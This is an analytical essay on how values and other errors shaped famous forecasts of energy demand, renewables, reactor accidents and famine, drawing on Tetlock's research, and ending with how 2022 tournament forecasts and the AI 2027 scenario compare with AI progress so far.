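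He also feared that reactors would spread the materials for nuclear weapons. He thought that if the United States gave up nuclear power and offered to help others do the same, its example would be politically irresistible, even in France. The United States never made the offer, so this prediction was never tested. But American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, and France still came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from them, which suggests that Lovins overrated American influence.

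### A good estimate of demand

The article gives several projections of American energy use in 2000, in quads (a quad is about 1.055 exajoules). Actual use was about 98 quads.

| Projection in 1976 | Quads in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Most official projections | 130–170 | 33–74% too high |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, Oak Ridge | 101–126, with the lower end more likely | 3–29% too high |
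| Lovins's soft path | 95 | 3% too low |
| Lowest figure before a National Research Council panel | 70 | 28% too low |

Lovins was less alone in this than his admirers suggest. Alvin Weinberg, the director of the Oak Ridge institute, was a leading advocate of nuclear power, yet the figures his institute thought most likely were about as accurate as Lovins's. Weinberg's group had reexamined population and economic trends, and had assumed much less conservation than Lovins did. So wanting more reactors did not prevent a good forecast of demand, and the lowest projection was much too low.

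Lovins was right about the main reason. Many officials and executives believed that energy use had to grow along with the economy. He thought that by soon after 2000 Americans could get twice as much benefit from each unit of energy, mostly with insulation, better engines and other existing equipment. In *A trip down the soft energy path*, a review of his own record published by Trellis, Lovins reported that energy use per dollar of national income nearly halved, though not until 2008.

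In the Brookings Institution's *40 Years Later* (2016), Lovins attributed about two-thirds of the energy saved since 1975 to technical efficiency and one-third to a change in the mix of goods and services. Energy use per dollar had fallen by 56 percent by 2015. Efficiency alone would have cut it by about 37 percent, and the country would have used roughly 40 percent more energy than it did.

Lovins had allowed that the mix of goods might change, partly because people might come to prefer simpler living. Evidence of that preference was harder to find. Alexis Madrigal, a historian of green technology, told Grist that nobody who drove an SUV to a distant suburb in 1998 would have thought they lived in a low-energy society.

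High prices after 1973 and 1979 also held demand down, and Lovins had not predicted the second oil shock. His expectations for later decades look less accurate. He thought Americans should be able to cut their energy use per person to perhaps a third or a quarter of the 1976 level between 2010 and 2040. They have recently used about 94 quads a year in total, and their use per person is still about four-fifths of the 1976 level.

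### A bad estimate of supply

Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, checked the other half of the soft path, its forecast for renewables. He wrote that Lovins had anticipated 30 percent of American energy, or about 32 exajoules, from small-scale renewables by 2000. New renewables supplied 3.2 exajoules, a tenth as much. A later version, Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, puts the forecast share at 33 percent, which makes little difference. Smil left out large hydroelectric dams, as Lovins had in his graph. Even with dams included, renewables supplied only 7 percent, according to Craig and colleagues.

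Smil pointed out that the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of nuclear capacity was also off by a factor of ten or more. He accused Lovins of the same "lack of critical thinking" as the nuclear advocates.

Fossil fuels filled the gap. Lovins had expected coal mining to peak at less than twice its 1975 level, and it went only slightly higher, to 2.16 times that level. But coal was supposed to serve only during a transition to other energy sources. By 2005, Charles Komanoff noted, the United States was using 25 percent more oil than in the mid-1970s and emitting 35 percent more greenhouse gases.

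Lovins replied at the Brookings Institution that his graph was "explicitly not a forecast" and showed what he had thought possible and plausible. He said the growth of renewables had depended on "aggressive support", but federal policy had been largely hostile to them for 32 of the 40 years since.

The 1976 text supports Lovins in calling the soft path a scenario. He described the proportions as "indicative and illustrative" and stated the condition about support. But he has since described it differently, tempted by its success. In *Energy Surprises for the 21st Century*, Lovins and Lotspeich (1999) recalled that critics had attacked him for "predicting" that efficiency would hold energy use far below official forecasts. If the demand figure counts as a prediction, the supply figures beside it arguably should too.

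Hostile policy also doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Lovins had claimed, without conditions, that in 1976 solar heating was already cheaper than electric heating almost anywhere in the United States. If he was right, many households should have bought solar heaters without aggressive support. He did list real barriers, including outdated building codes and the difficulty of borrowing money for equipment that saves fuel over decades, but these were also reasons to expect slow growth.

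The problem with Lovins's plan for transport was the supply of plant matter. He calculated that an industry 10 to 14 times the size of America's breweries and wineries could replace a third of the country's gasoline with alcohol fuels, or run the whole transport system if vehicles became three times as efficient. The comparison showed how large the factories would be, but not how much plant matter they would need. Smil tested nearly the same case with ethanol from corn and found that, even with transport three times as efficient as in 2000, the crop would take up about 75 percent of American farmland. Lovins had meant to use farm, forest and city wastes, which need no extra land, but Smil notes that farmers must leave much of their crop residue in the fields to protect the soil.

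### Why one estimate was better than the other

Lovins's values pushed both estimates in the direction he wanted. He needed demand to be low, because small renewable sources could not have supplied 170 quads. Supporters of nuclear power needed high demand to make reactors look necessary. Madrigal told Grist that anyone who expected electricity use to grow by 7 percent a year would conclude that only breeder reactors could keep up.

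His dislike of power stations probably improved his estimate of demand, because it led him to study insulation and engines that most official forecasters had ignored. He also reckoned that saving the equivalent of a barrel of oil a day often cost between nothing and $3,500, while supplying the same amount with new nuclear electricity cost $200,000 or more. When fuel prices rose, people had good reason to save energy, whatever they thought of nuclear power.

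Renewables had no such advantage, and slow growth in demand made it harder for them to expand. On the soft path, total use would rise by 20 quads, from 75 to 95. Soft technologies were to supply about 30 quads by 2000, so they had to meet all of the growth and also replace about 10 quads from existing mines, wells and power stations. After oil prices collapsed in 1985–86, few owners had reason to replace them. Someone with no preference between reactors and windmills could have noticed this difficulty in 1976, so value distortion probably explains part of Lovins's error on supply.

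### How often reactors melted

Opponents of nuclear power also disagreed with its promoters about accidents. In 1975 the NRC published a study by a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. The team listed ways in which valves, pumps and operators could fail, estimated how often each failure would happen, and combined the probabilities for every sequence that could melt a reactor's fuel. They put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs, with an upper estimate of about one in 3,000. They wrote in their summary that an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

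Lovins thought there was "no scientific basis for calculating the likelihood" of nuclear accidents and gave no figure of his own. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned on reactor safety, estimated the risk. According to the physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, it expected a meltdown every 2,000 reactor-years, with 5,000 deaths on average. Cohen gave Rasmussen's average as 400 deaths.

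Critics had good reason to doubt the calculation, because a single event can cause several failures at once. If a reactor has two backup generators that each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. Adding a one-in-1,000 chance of a flood that stops both makes the combined risk about eleven times as high. A 1978 review for the NRC concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, though the reviewers could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, ten weeks before fuel melted at Three Mile Island.

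Power reactors around the world have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which makes the comparison simple:

| In 20,000 reactor-years | Rasmussen | Union of Concerned Scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdowns | 1 | 10 | 5 reactors, in 3 accidents |
| Deaths | 400 | 50,000 | Fewer than 100 confirmed from radiation, with most projections between 4,000 and 60,000 |

The three accidents were Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. If Rasmussen's rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 percent. His main estimate was therefore probably too low, though the record is within his upper estimate. The critics' rate was too high by a factor of two or three. Counting smaller accidents in which fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit and Saint-Laurent in France, would bring the actual rate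 closer to the critics' rate.

Rasmussen's team had studied only American designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type without a strong containment building. American reactors have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with 0.25 expected on Rasmussen's estimate and 2.5 on the critics'. One meltdown is too few to show which estimate was better.

Rasmussen was more accurate about how an accident would happen. His team had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Fukushima supports the critics' point that failures can share a cause, since one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors.

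### How many people the accidents killed

A presidential commission expected Three Mile Island to cause either no cancer deaths or too few to detect. The Japanese government has attributed one cancer death to radiation from the Fukushima accident, but the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly among old people. Neither Rasmussen's figures nor the critics' included deaths related to evacuation.

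Most of the dispute concerns Chernobyl. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and by 2005 United Nations agencies had attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation. The larger numbers are projections of cancer:

| Projection | Eventual deaths |
|---|---|
| UN agencies (2005), the 600,000 most exposed people | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization (2006), including other contaminated areas of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Up to 9,000 |
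| Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006), all of Europe | 16,000, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000 |
| A report for Green members of the European Parliament (2006), worldwide | 30,000 to 60,000 |

Researchers project deaths from the Chernobyl accident by adding up everyone's radiation dose and multiplying the total by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. One estimate of the worldwide dose was 600,000 person-sieverts. If the risk is 5 percent per person-sievert, about 30,000 people will die. Nobody can check this by counting, because the deaths would be spread among hundreds of millions of people, many of whom will die of cancer anyway. If very small doses do no harm, the true number is much lower. Greenpeace published a figure of 93,000, and a 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and colleagues claimed nearly a million, but reviewers severely criticized the book's methods.

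The order of the studies in the table matches their sponsors' sympathies, but it also matches the number of people each study counted, which accounts for much of the difference between their results. Judged by the middle projections, Rasmussen's estimate of 400 deaths was far too low and the critics' estimate of 50,000 was too high. The critics' figures imply about 12,500 deaths so far in the United States alone, and nothing close to that has happened. Some campaigners also quoted a 1960s Atomic Energy Commission study whose worst accident scenario killed 45,000 people, and no accident has come near that.

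These numbers do not show that stopping reactors saved lives, since utilities often built coal-fired stations instead, and coal is deadlier.

### Solar power after 2000

Early forecasts of solar electricity were far too high. Smil cites one from 1980 by the Danish physicist Bent Sørensen, who expected solar panels to supply 11 percent of American energy by 2005, when they actually supplied 0.08 percent. Later projections greatly underestimated solar power's growth. In 2010 the International Energy Agency's main scenario, which it did not call a forecast, showed the world reaching 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, a level it passed around the start of 2015. By the end of 2024 the world had roughly 2,000 gigawatts.

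The cost of solar panels fell faster than most people expected. *The Road Not Yet Taken*, published by RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, puts the fall since 1976 at 99.9 percent. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey told a Brookings Institution audience that the cost drops by 20 to 25 percent each time cumulative production doubles. At 25 percent per doubling, 24 doublings would cut the cost by 99.9 percent. Smil was wrong about solar panels when he dismissed "exponentially declining costs" as a simplistic notion in 2006, just after the price of silicon had doubled.

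This supports Lovins's argument that mass production can make small devices cheaper, while each large power station remains a separate construction project. His figures for 2000 were still wrong. He admits in Trellis that renewables took off "roughly 35 years late", and Smil was right that such changes take decades.

Lovins also did not foresee which technology would succeed. In 1976 he listed cheap solar panels among the "exotic" methods that a solar economy could do without, and relied instead on rooftop heat collectors and fuels from plant matter. He rejected huge solar plants in the desert as the wrong scale for most needs, but developers have since built many of them. David Victor, a political scientist on the Brookings panel, said the country had ended up with more renewables and lower emissions than it otherwise would have, but also with "much more interconnection through power grids"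 than Lovins had wanted.

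## What the cases show about values and forecasting errors

Lovins hoped for an economy that ran on renewable energy and expected it decades too early. Ehrlich dreaded famine and also expected it too early. Of the two, only Lovins erred in the direction he would have liked. Two of the seven cases have two rows in the table because both sides made forecasts.

| Case and forecaster | What they wanted | What they predicted | Outcome | Direction of error | Best explanation apart from values |
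|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine: Ehrlich, the Paddocks | Fewer births, and food aid by triage | Mass famine in the 1970s | Famines killed roughly 3 to 4 million people, not hundreds of millions | Too pessimistic | Farm experts also underestimated the new seeds |
| *The Limits to Growth*: the MIT team | A deliberate limit on growth | Growth stops by about 2072, probably with a sudden fall | Growth continues, and no land shortage came by 2000 | Too pessimistic about land, undecided on collapse | Nobody knew how fast technology would improve |
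| Metals bet: Ehrlich's group | Restraint in population and consumption | Five metals cost more in 1990 than in 1980 | 36% cheaper in real terms | Too pessimistic | Prices were unusually high in 1980 |
| Metals bet: Simon | More people and free markets | The metals cost no more | 36% cheaper in real terms | None | A lucky decade |
| *Global 2000*: Barney and the agencies | Stronger policies on population and the environment | Food prices nearly double by 2000, and carbon dioxide rises by nearly a third | Food prices fell, and carbon dioxide rose as predicted | Too pessimistic about food, right about carbon dioxide | They expected expensive oil |
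| *The Resourceful Earth*: Simon and Kahn | Growth with little regulation | Cheaper food, cheap nuclear power, no unusual change in climate | Cheaper food, expensive reactors, a warming climate | Right about food, too optimistic about reactors and climate | Warming was not yet clear in 1984 |
| Official nuclear forecasts: US Atomic Energy Commission | More reactors | 850 to 1,400 GWe in the US by 2000 | About 98 GWe | Far too high | Demand for electricity grew much more slowly |
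| IIASA: Häfele's team | Enough energy for poor countries | A huge nuclear expansion by 2030 | Total energy use near the low scenario, nuclear far below it | Nuclear far too high | They extended the trends of the 1970s |
| Opponents of nuclear power: Lovins | A decentralized society without reactors | 95 quads of energy use in 2000, about a third from small renewables | 98 quads, with a tenth of the renewables | Demand about right, renewables far too high | Oil prices collapsed in 1985–86 |

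### Hope and fear

People may predict what they hope for. The Atomic Energy Commission is the clearest example, but Häfele's forecasts of breeder reactors, Lovins's of renewables, and Simon and Kahn's of cheap reactors also fit the pattern.

The commission predicted what it wanted, but wishful thinking does not explain the pessimists' errors. Ehrlich predicted what he feared, and the Union of Concerned Scientists overestimated the rate of meltdowns, which it presumably did not hope for.

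Perhaps part of Ehrlich wanted to be proved right. But if predicting an outcome counts as wishing for it, even when the forecaster dreads it, no evidence could count against the hypothesis that forecasts express wishes.

### Forecasts that justify action

A better hypothesis is that people predict whatever would justify the policy they favor. Mass famine would have justified population control, rapid growth in demand would have justified building reactors, and a stable climate would have justified not restricting fossil fuels. This hypothesis explains Ehrlich's predictions and the commission's equally well.

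The match between famine forecasts and support for birth control may be weak evidence that wishes biased the forecasts. Anyone who sincerely expected famine had a reason to favor birth control, even if their wishes had not affected the forecast.

Some forecasts also weakened the forecaster's own case. Ehrlich wrote that famine would come despite any crash programs, which weakened the argument for starting one. Weinberg, a leading advocate of nuclear power, ran the institute that produced one of the lowest mainstream forecasts of energy demand. In 2000 the IAEA published a low estimate in which nuclear capacity shrank.

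A forecast can be biased toward action even when forecasters aren't deceiving themselves. Suppose a utility thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, and that each unit of shortage costs three times as much as a unit of spare capacity. Its cheapest plan is to build 175 units, because a surplus is then three times as likely as a shortage. If it then publishes 175 as its forecast, demand will turn out lower three times in four. Ehrlich did something similar when he recommended planning for the pessimists' estimate and then presented that estimate as a prediction.

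Economists call this asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other. Auffhammer (2005), in *The Rationality Of EIA Forecasts Under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*, found strong evidence of it in the Energy Information Administration's forecasts of oil, coal and gas prices, and of national income. But researchers using such a test infer the asymmetry from the errors themselves, so an agency that kept making the same honest mistake could look much like one that skewed its forecasts on purpose.

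### Mistakes that both sides made

The MIT team's table of mineral reserves and most of the forecasts by American utilities left out prices. The team wanted growth to stop and the utilities wanted it to continue, so their values are a poor explanation for the omission they shared.

Energy forecasts in general support the idea that forecasters shared an error. Nearly all the American forecasts of the 1970s were too high, and Craig and colleagues found that forecasters also systematically underestimated their uncertainty. Even in the IAEA's 1975 forecast of nuclear capacity, weak demand for electricity accounts for most of the error.

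Some of the forecasts erred by extending trends, but Ehrlich and Barney's agencies would have done better to extend them. Farmers had been raising their harvests for years when Ehrlich predicted that they would fall behind, and Barney's agencies expected food prices to rise after decades of decline. Like the energy forecasts, theirs underestimated how much people would change their behavior. Farmers adopted new seeds, manufacturers found substitutes for metals, and households and factories used less fuel.

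That explanation does not work for reactors, breeders and small renewables, where forecasters expected people to do more than they did. In each case the forecaster liked the technology. Some of the error was probably ordinary optimism about costs, but these are the cases where forecasters' values seem most likely to have distorted their predictions.

Later evidence does not show whether utilities overestimate demand out of habit or self-interest. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018) examined forecasts that twelve utilities in the western United States made in the mid-2000s, three decades after the oil embargo. Most had overestimated the growth of both total consumption and peak demand. They may have repeated an old mistake, but utilities that profit from what they build also have a reason to expect growth.

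### Tetlock's experts

Seven disputes are too few to settle this, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a much larger set of forecasts. In the mid-1980s he began asking people who analyzed politics and economics for a living to make predictions, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They made about 28,000 predictions, according to a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

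In his opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock concluded that "what experts think matters far less than how they think." He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea. Foxes draw on many ideas and put up with ambiguity. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scored zero:

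| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation, case by case | 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.070 |

Simple extrapolation predicted better than the foxes did, although it had made the energy forecasts of the early 1970s badly wrong. A rule that works well on average can still fail badly when a trend breaks.

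Experts on the left and right did not differ significantly in accuracy. Tetlock also placed experts on a scale from "doomsters" to "boomsters", according to their optimism about human potential. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports a weak but statistically significant link between this scale and accuracy, without giving its direction. Tetlock and Gardner later wrote that optimism and pessimism did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. Their hedgehogs included doomsters who thought the world was running out of everything and boomsters who thought people could find a substitute for everything.

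LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that moderates forecast more accurately than extreme optimists or extreme pessimists. The extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and the extreme pessimists the chance of change for the worse.

Values may matter a good deal in forecasting, even though Tetlock's results are sometimes taken to show that they hardly do. Suppose one camp overestimates a quantity by 20 percent because it wants a high figure, and another underestimates it by 20 percent because it wants a low one. Their average errors will be the same size, so ideology will appear to make no difference even though it caused all the error. Tetlock also found that extremists forecast poorly. This could be because strong convictions distort judgment or because rigid thinkers are drawn to extreme views, and his figures cannot easily separate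 the two explanations.

He also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before an event, each expert gave the probability that their own view of the situation was right, and the probability of the event if it was right or wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives the amount by which they ought to shift. Imagine an expert who is 80 percent sure of a theory. The theory gives an event a 90 percent chance, the rival theory gives it 30 percent, and the event does not happen. The expert's confidence should become

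(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

and so fall by 44 percentage points. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs moved only 19 percent as far as they should have, and foxes 59 percent. In this example, the hedgehog would still be about 72 percent sure and the fox about 54 percent. When events proved them right, hedgehogs moved 80 percent of the proper distance and foxes 60 percent, so the hedgehogs learned much more from success than from failure.

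Several of the excuses Tetlock listed from experts for their failed forecasts also appear in the seven cases. Ehrlich said his scenarios were right but early, and Lovins said the same about his forecast for renewables. Another excuse is that the forecast was the right mistake to make, which is close to Ehrlich's claim that people in 1968 should have been thinking about famine anyway. Optimists make a similar excuse when they blame governments for progress that didn't happen.

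Foxes had a weakness too. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine several detailed scenarios, they judged each one more likely, and their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. Foxes did this more than hedgehogs, and the exercise made their forecasts worse.

An obvious objection to applying these findings to energy or population is that they come from short-range forecasts. *Long range subjective probability*, which reuses some of Tetlock's old questions about national borders and nuclear powers, notes that his main study concerned events one, three or five years ahead. Hardly anyone who makes a fifty-year forecast can learn from the result and try again, as experts can with a five-year one. LeCompte reports that experts who did well on the shorter questions also did well on the longer ones, but even five years is short for energy forecasts, because a power station can take longer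 than that to build.

### Experts on the cost of energy

If people predict what they hope for, those who work in an industry should be unusually optimistic about its technology. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, pooled 16 surveys that allow a rough test of this. In these surveys, 169 American and European experts estimated what nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from plant matter, and carbon capture would cost in 2030.

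Each expert gave a best case (P10, with a 10 percent chance that the cost would be lower), a middle estimate (P50) and a worst case (P90). Nemet and colleagues measured uncertainty as

(P90 − P10) ÷ P50

An expert who gave 4, 6 and 10 cents would score 1. A higher score means less confidence. They then used regressions to compare experts, controlling for technology, survey design and the research budgets the experts were told to assume.

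Academics gave ranges about 12 percent wider than people in industry did. Nuclear experts accounted for most of this difference, although the paper elsewhere describes nuclear academics as less uncertain than those in industry. The survey method mattered more than where the experts worked. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33 percent wider than those who answered online or by mail, mainly because their best cases were more optimistic.

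Experts' optimism did not vary consistently with where they worked. Academics gave more optimistic best cases than people in industry for nuclear power and carbon capture, but were more pessimistic about biofuels. The two groups did not differ appreciably on solar power. The carbon capture result rests on only 18 observations, but the nuclear result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a stake in a technology makes people optimistic about it. Nemet and colleagues suggest that the experts' forecasts differed because they had seen different things. For example, few reactors were being built in Europe or America, while solar panels were spreading quickly.

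However, an employer is only a rough guide to what someone wants. A professor who has spent thirty years on reactor design may care more about nuclear power than an engineer who could move to a gas company. The surveys also asked specialists in each technology, so they include few people like Lovins who wanted one of the technologies to fail. And they measured optimism and confidence, not accuracy, so they can't show whether a group that gave wide ranges was wisely cautious or knew less.

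### Forecasts as part of politics

Values may enter forecasts through institutions, which surveys of individuals miss. In *The Politics of Energy Forecasting*, Baumgartner and Midttun (1987) compared how forecasts were made in Canada, Denmark, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the United States, and also studied the IIASA model. They argued that every modeler has to make assumptions, and that scientific practice, ideology, economic interests and political needs all influence these assumptions. The assumptions chosen often help one side in a dispute.

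Aykut describes the comparison in *Reassembling Energy Policy* as a study of organization. A forecasting committee brings together some ministries, companies and experts and leaves others out. It can therefore strengthen or break up an existing alliance, whatever its members privately hope for.

Aykut's own history of France and West Germany shows how this worked. The French planning bureau brought officials, industry and union leaders together around forecasts of electricity demand from Électricité de France, the state monopoly that would build the power stations. These forecasts helped win agreement for a faster nuclear program after 1973. In West Germany, forecasts predicted an "energy gap" if the government did nothing. Alternative forecasts, which drew attention to energy saving and renewables, appeared in the 1970s and 1980s when civil society groups began building their own models.

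A forecast can serve somebody's interests and still be right. The California Energy Commission's forecast of slower growth supported a policy, and it was correct. Craig and colleagues describe officials who commission studies to give "technical respectability" to decisions they have already made, but also agencies that commission them to make an overambitious goal more realistic.

William Hogan offered a broader defense of modeling in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy*, although he was not replying to Baumgartner and Midttun. He called large modeling efforts "inherently problematic" and largely accepted Lovins's criticism that they extended fixed patterns into a changing world. But he argued that people had learned a great deal about energy policy from the modeling done since 1973. This is compatible with Baumgartner and Midttun's account, since people can learn from a biased model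 if they can inspect and change its assumptions.

### When more science deepens the dispute

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argued that better evidence often drives the two sides further apart. In his explanation, nature is complicated enough that sound facts support several positions, so each side can assemble a respectable case for what it already values without lying or doing bad research. He called this an "excess of objectivity".

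Sarewitz illustrated the argument with the American presidential election of 2000. The official margin in Florida was 537 votes, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. A later unofficial recount found that the winner depended on the rules for a valid ballot, even though counting votes seems purely technical. He thought that a panel of experts on statistics, voting machines and perception would have produced more disagreement. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count.

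Sarewitz also thought that scientists' disciplines could be linked to their values. He cited the economist Richard Norgaard on the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, Bjørn Lomborg's optimistic book of 2001. Economists, whose field treats scarcity as something innovation overcomes, were generally sympathetic, while many ecologists were outraged. Simon, an economist, and Ehrlich, a biologist, had disagreed in the same way twenty years earlier. If Sarewitz is right, removing every conflict of interest would not have made the two men agree, and their rival lists of bets in 1995 suggest the same.

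Sarewitz's argument is strongest when people are deciding what matters, and weaker when they have agreed on what to measure. Predictions that named a date could be checked clearly against deaths from famine, the price of tin and the number of working reactors. Evidence also changed Simon's mind about population and helped governments agree to protect the ozone layer. Sarewitz can reply that substitutes for the harmful chemicals made that agreement easier, but even so, more science does not always deepen a dispute.

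### The forecasts that people remember

*The Population Bomb* was a bestseller, but few people outside demography have heard of the United Nations' 1963 population projection, which was almost exactly right. A warning that people heed can also be forgotten, because no disaster follows.

People will overestimate how often forecasts fail if they remember failures more readily than other forecasts. If 200 of 1,000 forecasts fail badly, and people remember half of those failures but only one in twenty of the other forecasts, they will remember 100 failures and 40 others. Judging from memory, they will conclude that about 70 percent of forecasts fail badly, when the true figure is 20 percent.

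Bad forecasters, like bad forecasts, are probably more likely to become famous. Tetlock found a mild tendency for better-known experts to be less accurate, and the most overconfident experts tended to appear most often in the media. A list of famous predictions is therefore weak evidence about typical ones. The missing cases are hard to fill in because forecasters seldom check old work, as Koomey and colleagues complained.

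The seven cases are also a biased sample. They are well known as disputes between people who wanted different futures, so they were bound to show forecasts that matched what the forecasters wanted. They leave out quiet disagreements among people with the same goals, and most of the people who, like Weinberg, reached a conclusion that did not help their cause.

The seven cases are also not fully independent. Ehrlich appears in both the famine case and the bet, and Simon in both the bet and the reply to *Global 2000*. The nuclear forecasts, the IIASA study and Lovins's soft path all concern energy demand around the same oil shocks. If each error had an even chance of fitting a hypothesis by luck, all seven would fit with a probability of 1 in 128, assuming the cases were independent. They are closer to three independent cases, for which the probability would be 1 in 8.

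So the cases can refute general claims but not establish them. Ehrlich's famine forecast refutes the claim that people always predict what they hope for, and Lovins's renewables forecast refutes the claim that only pessimists and nuclear agencies make large errors. The cases also show particular ways a preference could influence a number in a forecast, such as a 2 percent cost advantage for breeders. They cannot show how often this happens or how much error it usually causes. To find out, someone would have to collect long-range forecasts, including the unremarkable ones, from people who want different things before anyone knows the outcome, as Tetlock did with short-range forecasts.

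## How forecasts of AI have fared so far

In 2022 researchers began collecting forecasts, before anyone knew the outcomes, from people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity. The older disputes lack this kind of evidence. Some of those forecasts can now be checked, along with others by people who expected a great deal from AI and people who expected little. They cover what AI can do, how much it changes work and the economy, and how much harm it causes, and a forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

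### The 2022 tournament

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a contest that ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with proven forecasting records. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

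Both groups had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
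| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. The superforecasters had put the odds against this at about 42 to 1, and the experts at about 11 to 1.

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply, and the results would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on whether language models kept improving, so together they may provide little more evidence than one outcome would alone.

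The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from technology in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general faith in progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

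Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also done worse than simple extrapolation. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

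### Were the more worried forecasters more accurate?

According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

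The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the participants' accuracy gives no reason to favor the views of either the more worried or the less worried.

This result is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because many of the 38 questions were about other subjects. The more worried group's forecasts were closer on the four AI outcomes. But someone could foresee the Olympiad medal because they understood language models and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of them.

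### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress up to 2027, when AI automates its own development and quickly becomes superintelligent. The project checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It converted each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 100 percent means that reality kept to the scenario's schedule, and put the overall pace at about 65 percent.

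| | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top US companies |

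AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72 percent, but it rose only 2.5 points over the forecast period. Its descriptions of how people would use AI were more accurate. It predicted that agents that book and buy things would struggle to attract users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, which is roughly what happened.

The overall score depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally would put the average pace at 75 percent, but the authors averaged by category, which gave them a lower grade.

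They graded themselves more generously on coding "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of their 2025 model, but at 66 percent of the pace on the graph they had shown readers, which contained an error. Forecasters should answer for what they said at the time, so 66 percent is the fairer score.

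It is also unclear how likely the authors thought their scenario was. They had called it their best guess, but one of them wrote in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* that it was roughly the 80th percentile of how fast things might go. By that estimate, there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario.

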